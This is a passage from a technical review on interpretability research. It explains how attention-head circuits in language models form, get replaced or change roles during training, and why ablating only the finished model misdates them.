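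Checkpoints don't solve this problem if the researcher picks out the important heads in the final model and traces only those back through training. That record would show D working long before V, which would wrongly suggest that D once worked without the information it depends on. To find U, the researcher has to search all the heads again at every checkpoint.

A part can stop performing its original function because another part replaces it or because its own function changes. It may also have been necessary only while the rest of the network was learning. Knocking out parts of the finished network is misleading in each case, but in different ways.

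### Induction heads in three language models

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) searched all the heads of three language models at up to 10 checkpoints each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters each. OLMoE 1B-7B has 7 billion parameters but uses about a billion of them for each token.

Xu tested the heads on 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A later occurs again. A head's selectivity for induction is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its typical attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity was at least 50. Xu measured other kinds of head in the same way, with different target positions and thresholds.

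The table shows how much text each model had read when it first passed two milestones.

| Model | Three induction heads (selectivity 50 or more) | Thirty previous-token heads (selectivity 30 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | about 6 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 117 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 20 billion |

The milestones don't show which kind of head formed first, even though the downstream heads reached theirs first in OLMo and both kinds reached theirs together in the other two models. Each milestone marks when a model has a certain number of heads, not when the first one forms, and the previous-token milestone requires ten times as many heads. In the small network that Singh and colleagues analyzed, a single previous-token head could support three induction heads, so a circuit may need far fewer than thirty previous-token heads. In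 a companion analysis that Xu reproduces, previous-token heads form within the first 2.1% of training in every model. For OLMo that is about 64 billion tokens, well before the milestone at 117 billion.

The ties are no more informative. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so everything that formed earlier appears there at once. Pythia's previous checkpoint in the study is at 1.1 billion tokens, which leaves a gap of more than 5 billion tokens in which either kind of head could have formed first.

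The choice of measure also changes the dates. The selectivity of the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia model rose from only 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens to 172 at 6.3 billion. But its outputs had become much more varied by 0.5 billion tokens, which Xu treats as a general sign that a head is specializing. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) shows that heads can develop an attention pattern before or after they become useful. In a Pythia model at about 1 billion tokens, some heads already attended to the previous token, but ablating them revealed no function. In OLMo 1B at 2 billion tokens, ablating a group of heads did clear damage before they had developed the attention pattern that the study used to classify them.

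### A third of the heads in common

Xu's main result on turnover is the overlap between the induction heads at formation (the first checkpoint at which any head passed the test) and those at the end of training. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

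The same overlap between the original and final induction heads can come from different histories. OLMo lost none of its original heads, and its figures are consistent with one head at formation and two that joined later, so one head out of three would be shared. Pythia's figures are consistent with five heads at formation, three of which dropped out, and one that joined later, so two heads out of six would be shared.

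Some of the heads that dropped out had been among the strongest. OLMoE's two most selective induction heads had selectivity scores of 165 and 156 when the circuit formed, but ended training at 3 and 1. Another head rose from 25 to 165. A researcher who studied only the final OLMoE model would therefore date the circuit from heads that were not its main ones when it formed.

A head can lose its induction pattern and still contribute to induction, so Xu also ablated the heads that had dropped out. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the random sequences.

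| Heads removed | What they had become by the end | Change at formation | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three that dropped out | attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | induction heads | not given | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: one that dropped out | attention sink | not given | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: another that dropped out | duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: several that joined late | induction heads | −1.7 | −4.3 |

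An attention sink is a head that gives much of its attention to the first token, whatever the text. Heads that became sinks no longer mattered for induction. Removing them from the finished models had about the same effect as removing random heads from the same layers.

A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier copy of the current token. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads became duplicate-token heads. Xu ablated one of them separately and found that it was still necessary. A third head, which had attended to duplicates at every checkpoint and never showed the induction pattern, was also necessary. Removing this third head caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

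Xu explains this by treating duplicate detection as one step of induction. That fits the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, in which a head of this kind is upstream of the induction head. If OLMoE works this way, the head's role shifted from the downstream end of the circuit to the upstream end. Xu didn't trace which later heads read from this head, but it is in an earlier layer than three of the model's four final induction heads.

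These results come from a single author's preprint and one training run of each model. Xu expects different heads to join or drop out in other runs. Only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads, so the claim that such heads stay necessary rests on one model. The finished models were also only about 4–5% accurate on the random sequences, so a loss of 3 points removes most of their accuracy. But chance affects the measurement more when the baseline is this low, which is why Xu compared each result with several random ablations. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show whether one head took over as another dropped out or whether there was a gap.

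### Replacement by an equivalent head

Other studies have found turnover in other circuits. Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary, in which "John" occurs twice and the right answer is "Mary". They used Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuit has three steps:

1. Induction heads, or duplicate-token heads in some models, detect that "John" has occurred twice.
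2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the model improved at the task or just before. Copy-suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, though at varying speeds and strengths.

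The upstream type of head therefore tended to appear first or at about the same time, as the sequence inference predicts. But induction heads have many uses besides this task, so they could have formed early for reasons unrelated to the name-mover heads. The curves also sum the scores of all heads of each type, which hides any turnover among them.

Tigges and colleagues plotted individual heads in Pythia-160M and saw them changing roles during training. One name-mover head acquired its role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", lost its role just as a head six layers later took on more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

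Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method had changed along with the heads by measuring how much each step still mattered. They calculated the damage from ablating the heads of one type as a share of the damage from ablating everything that could feed the next step. The share for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads stayed above 70%, and the other shares were generally above 50%. None shifted sharply once the circuit had formed, so the three-step algorithm outlasted some of the heads that carried it out. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance stable during such changes, but they didn't test this.

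The heads that make a verb agree with its subject also change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measured which heads were necessary and sufficient for agreement at different checkpoints of Pythia models. In the one-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 were responsible for almost all of the agreement early on. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. None of the models examined had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000.

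A head that has been replaced can even make performance worse. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three heads in the same layer on one task. One contributed early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and the third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the result. A knockout done only at that point would suggest that these heads interfere with the task and would not reveal that they had once supported it.

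Turnover doesn't happen everywhere. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in a model with 14 million parameters, heads classified as induction heads kept that behavior throughout training. The paper suggests that circuits may be more rigid in small models. Tigges and colleagues found instead that circuits were steadier in their larger models. The two results measure different things, since the first follows the behavior of particular heads and the second compares the full list of components in a circuit.

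A model's representations may also outlast the heads that produce them. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features across 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Features are directions in a layer's activity that correspond to recognizable patterns in the text. In the smaller model, most of the features that emerged during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints.

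In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features that respond to repeated sequences arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues call this order consistent with the dependence of induction heads on previous-token heads. But it is only the order in which one middle layer came to represent these patterns, and it doesn't show which heads produced them at each point in training.

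When one head has replaced another in the same job during training, a knockout experiment on the final model correctly identifies the job but attributes it to the later head, and the original head looks irrelevant. The evidence that such replacement happens in language models is fairly strong. Several studies report it for different circuits, and some of them ablated heads at several checkpoints rather than relying only on attention patterns. However, most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, and it doesn't show how often the upstream heads of an induction circuit formed later than the downstream ones.

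### Heads that change jobs

A head can also start doing a job that no part of the network did before. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent a task the model has inferred from examples in the prompt (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*). To find function-vector heads, they averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task and inserted the average into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled. If this raised the score of the right answer, the head carried information about the task.

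In the finished models, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on such tasks. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while leaving the strongest function-vector heads in place did about as little damage as removing random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt then looked at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads emerged at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction, which is not very surprising because induction scores had mostly leveled off before function-vector scores began to rise.

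Accuracy on these tasks began to improve at about step 1,000, when the induction heads appeared. The function-vector heads did not appear until about step 16,000, so something else must have produced the early improvement, and it may have included some of the same heads in their earlier role. We would wrongly conclude from knockouts of the finished models that the ability to infer tasks arrived with the function-vector heads.

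Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the link. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, and the better mechanism later replaces them. Or some heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for function-vector heads whose induction scores were always low. The second is hard to reconcile with the ablations, because removing function-vector heads that had little to do with induction still hurt performance substantially.

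Changes in a head's job are easier to see in small transformers with one head per layer, because no other head in the layer can take over. *Beyond Induction Heads* studies a network of this kind, whose accuracy rises in three phases. In the table, the query is the final item, which the network has to label.

| Phase | First-layer head attends to | Second-layer head attends to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
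| 1 | the query itself | the query itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | the labels | the query itself | about 75% |
| 3 | the item before each label | the labels | 100% |

The finished circuit resembles an induction circuit, with an upstream head that joins each label to the item before it and a downstream head that reads the result. Knocking out the upstream head would show that the downstream head needs it, but would not reveal the first-layer head's two earlier jobs. Attention to the labels appeared before the final circuit, but in the other layer. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly even though the circuits still changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve doesn't rule out abrupt changes in the circuits.

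The best evidence that components change jobs comes from the later study by Singh and colleagues, because they exchanged weights between checkpoints. When each kind of character keeps the same label throughout training, the network can solve their matching task either by induction or by memorizing which label belongs to a character and attending to that label wherever it appears in the sequence.

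The researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence to tell the strategies apart. After the swap, a network that uses induction gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the original. The network used mainly induction at first and mainly memory later, and both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers put the final second layer into each earlier checkpoint, the network behaved much as it had originally at every checkpoint after the initial plateau. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the switch stopped there. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current token, and the second-layer induction heads became part of the new strategy.

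Singh and colleagues capture this in a toy model with four vectors. With a single number in place of each vector, its loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)².

Here a stands for the first layer's role in induction, d for its role in the memory strategy, and b and c for the second-layer computations that both strategies use. The small positive number μ makes the memory strategy better in the long run, and α makes a and d compete. In the simulations, d has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, so d learns more slowly. At first a, b and c grow together, but a returns to zero as d forms.

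At the end of training in the simplified version, b, c and d are all 1. With μ at 0.1, setting any of them to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1.1. Parts b and c formed with a, which is no longer there, and the upstream part d formed last. A knockout study would find that b, c and d all depend on each other, and someone using the co-emergence inference would wrongly conclude that all three formed together.

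In the real network, the second layer still relied heavily on the first at the end of training. Preventing the first layer from influencing the second layer's keys lowered accuracy on a test of the memory strategy from 98.7% to 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Yet a one-layer network can learn the memory strategy too, so the dependence seems to reflect the strategies' shared history more than what the final task requires.

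Inferring the order of formation from causal dependence is less reliable when a component changes roles than when an equivalent one replaces it. When an equivalent head takes over, the upstream role is still older than the downstream head that depends on it. In this network, the first-layer heads took up most of their present role after the second-layer heads had formed, so the inferred order is wrong for the roles too. The exchange of weights makes the evidence strong for this small network. The evidence for language models is moderate, because Yin and Steinhardt's case rests on scores at eight checkpoints and Xu's on ablations in a single model.

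The data can affect whether the change happens. When Singh and colleagues made the matching character in the sequence exactly the same picture as the final one, induction became as good as memory in the long run, and the network kept using induction.

### Parts needed only for learning

A part might also be needed to build a circuit but not to run it, like the supports that biologists propose for structures that now stand without them. If researchers knocked out such a part after training, it would seem never to have mattered, and if it had already disappeared, they could not test it this way at all.

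The evidence is weakest for parts that were needed only while a later structure formed. Many parts are useful early and idle later, such as the Pythia heads that became attention sinks, but that doesn't show that anything else depended on them to form. To show that, a researcher has to remove the part during training and find that the later structure fails to appear.

The experiments closest to this test mostly suggest the opposite. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, the network skipped the earlier phases and went straight to the final circuit when examples of the same class varied so much that they were hard to memorize. The final circuit therefore doesn't always need the earlier ones. Phase 2 also seemed to vanish when there were many classes, but this is weaker evidence, because the phase is then hard to see. In a simplified version with two tasks, the paper's formula gives a phase 2 accuracy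 of about 79% with 8 classes and 56% with 32, compared with 50% in phase 1.

Singh and colleagues trained a network on data where induction never helped, and it still learned the memory strategy. So induction normally came before the memory strategy but was not necessary for it.

One result in their study does resemble a temporary need, but in the opposite direction. The network trained with random labels got stuck, while a network that could also memorize labels developed induction quickly. The incentive to memorize thus helped induction form, even though induction doesn't use memorized labels. But the two strategies shared the second layer, which stays in use. Induction could later do without memorizable labels, but these are a feature of the training data, not a component that a knockout might have missed.

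Whether function-vector heads need induction heads in order to develop is still an open question. The altered model of Şahin and colleagues learned to infer tasks despite having far fewer induction heads. This counts against a strong version of the dependence, although the model still had some induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop, but they didn't run that experiment.
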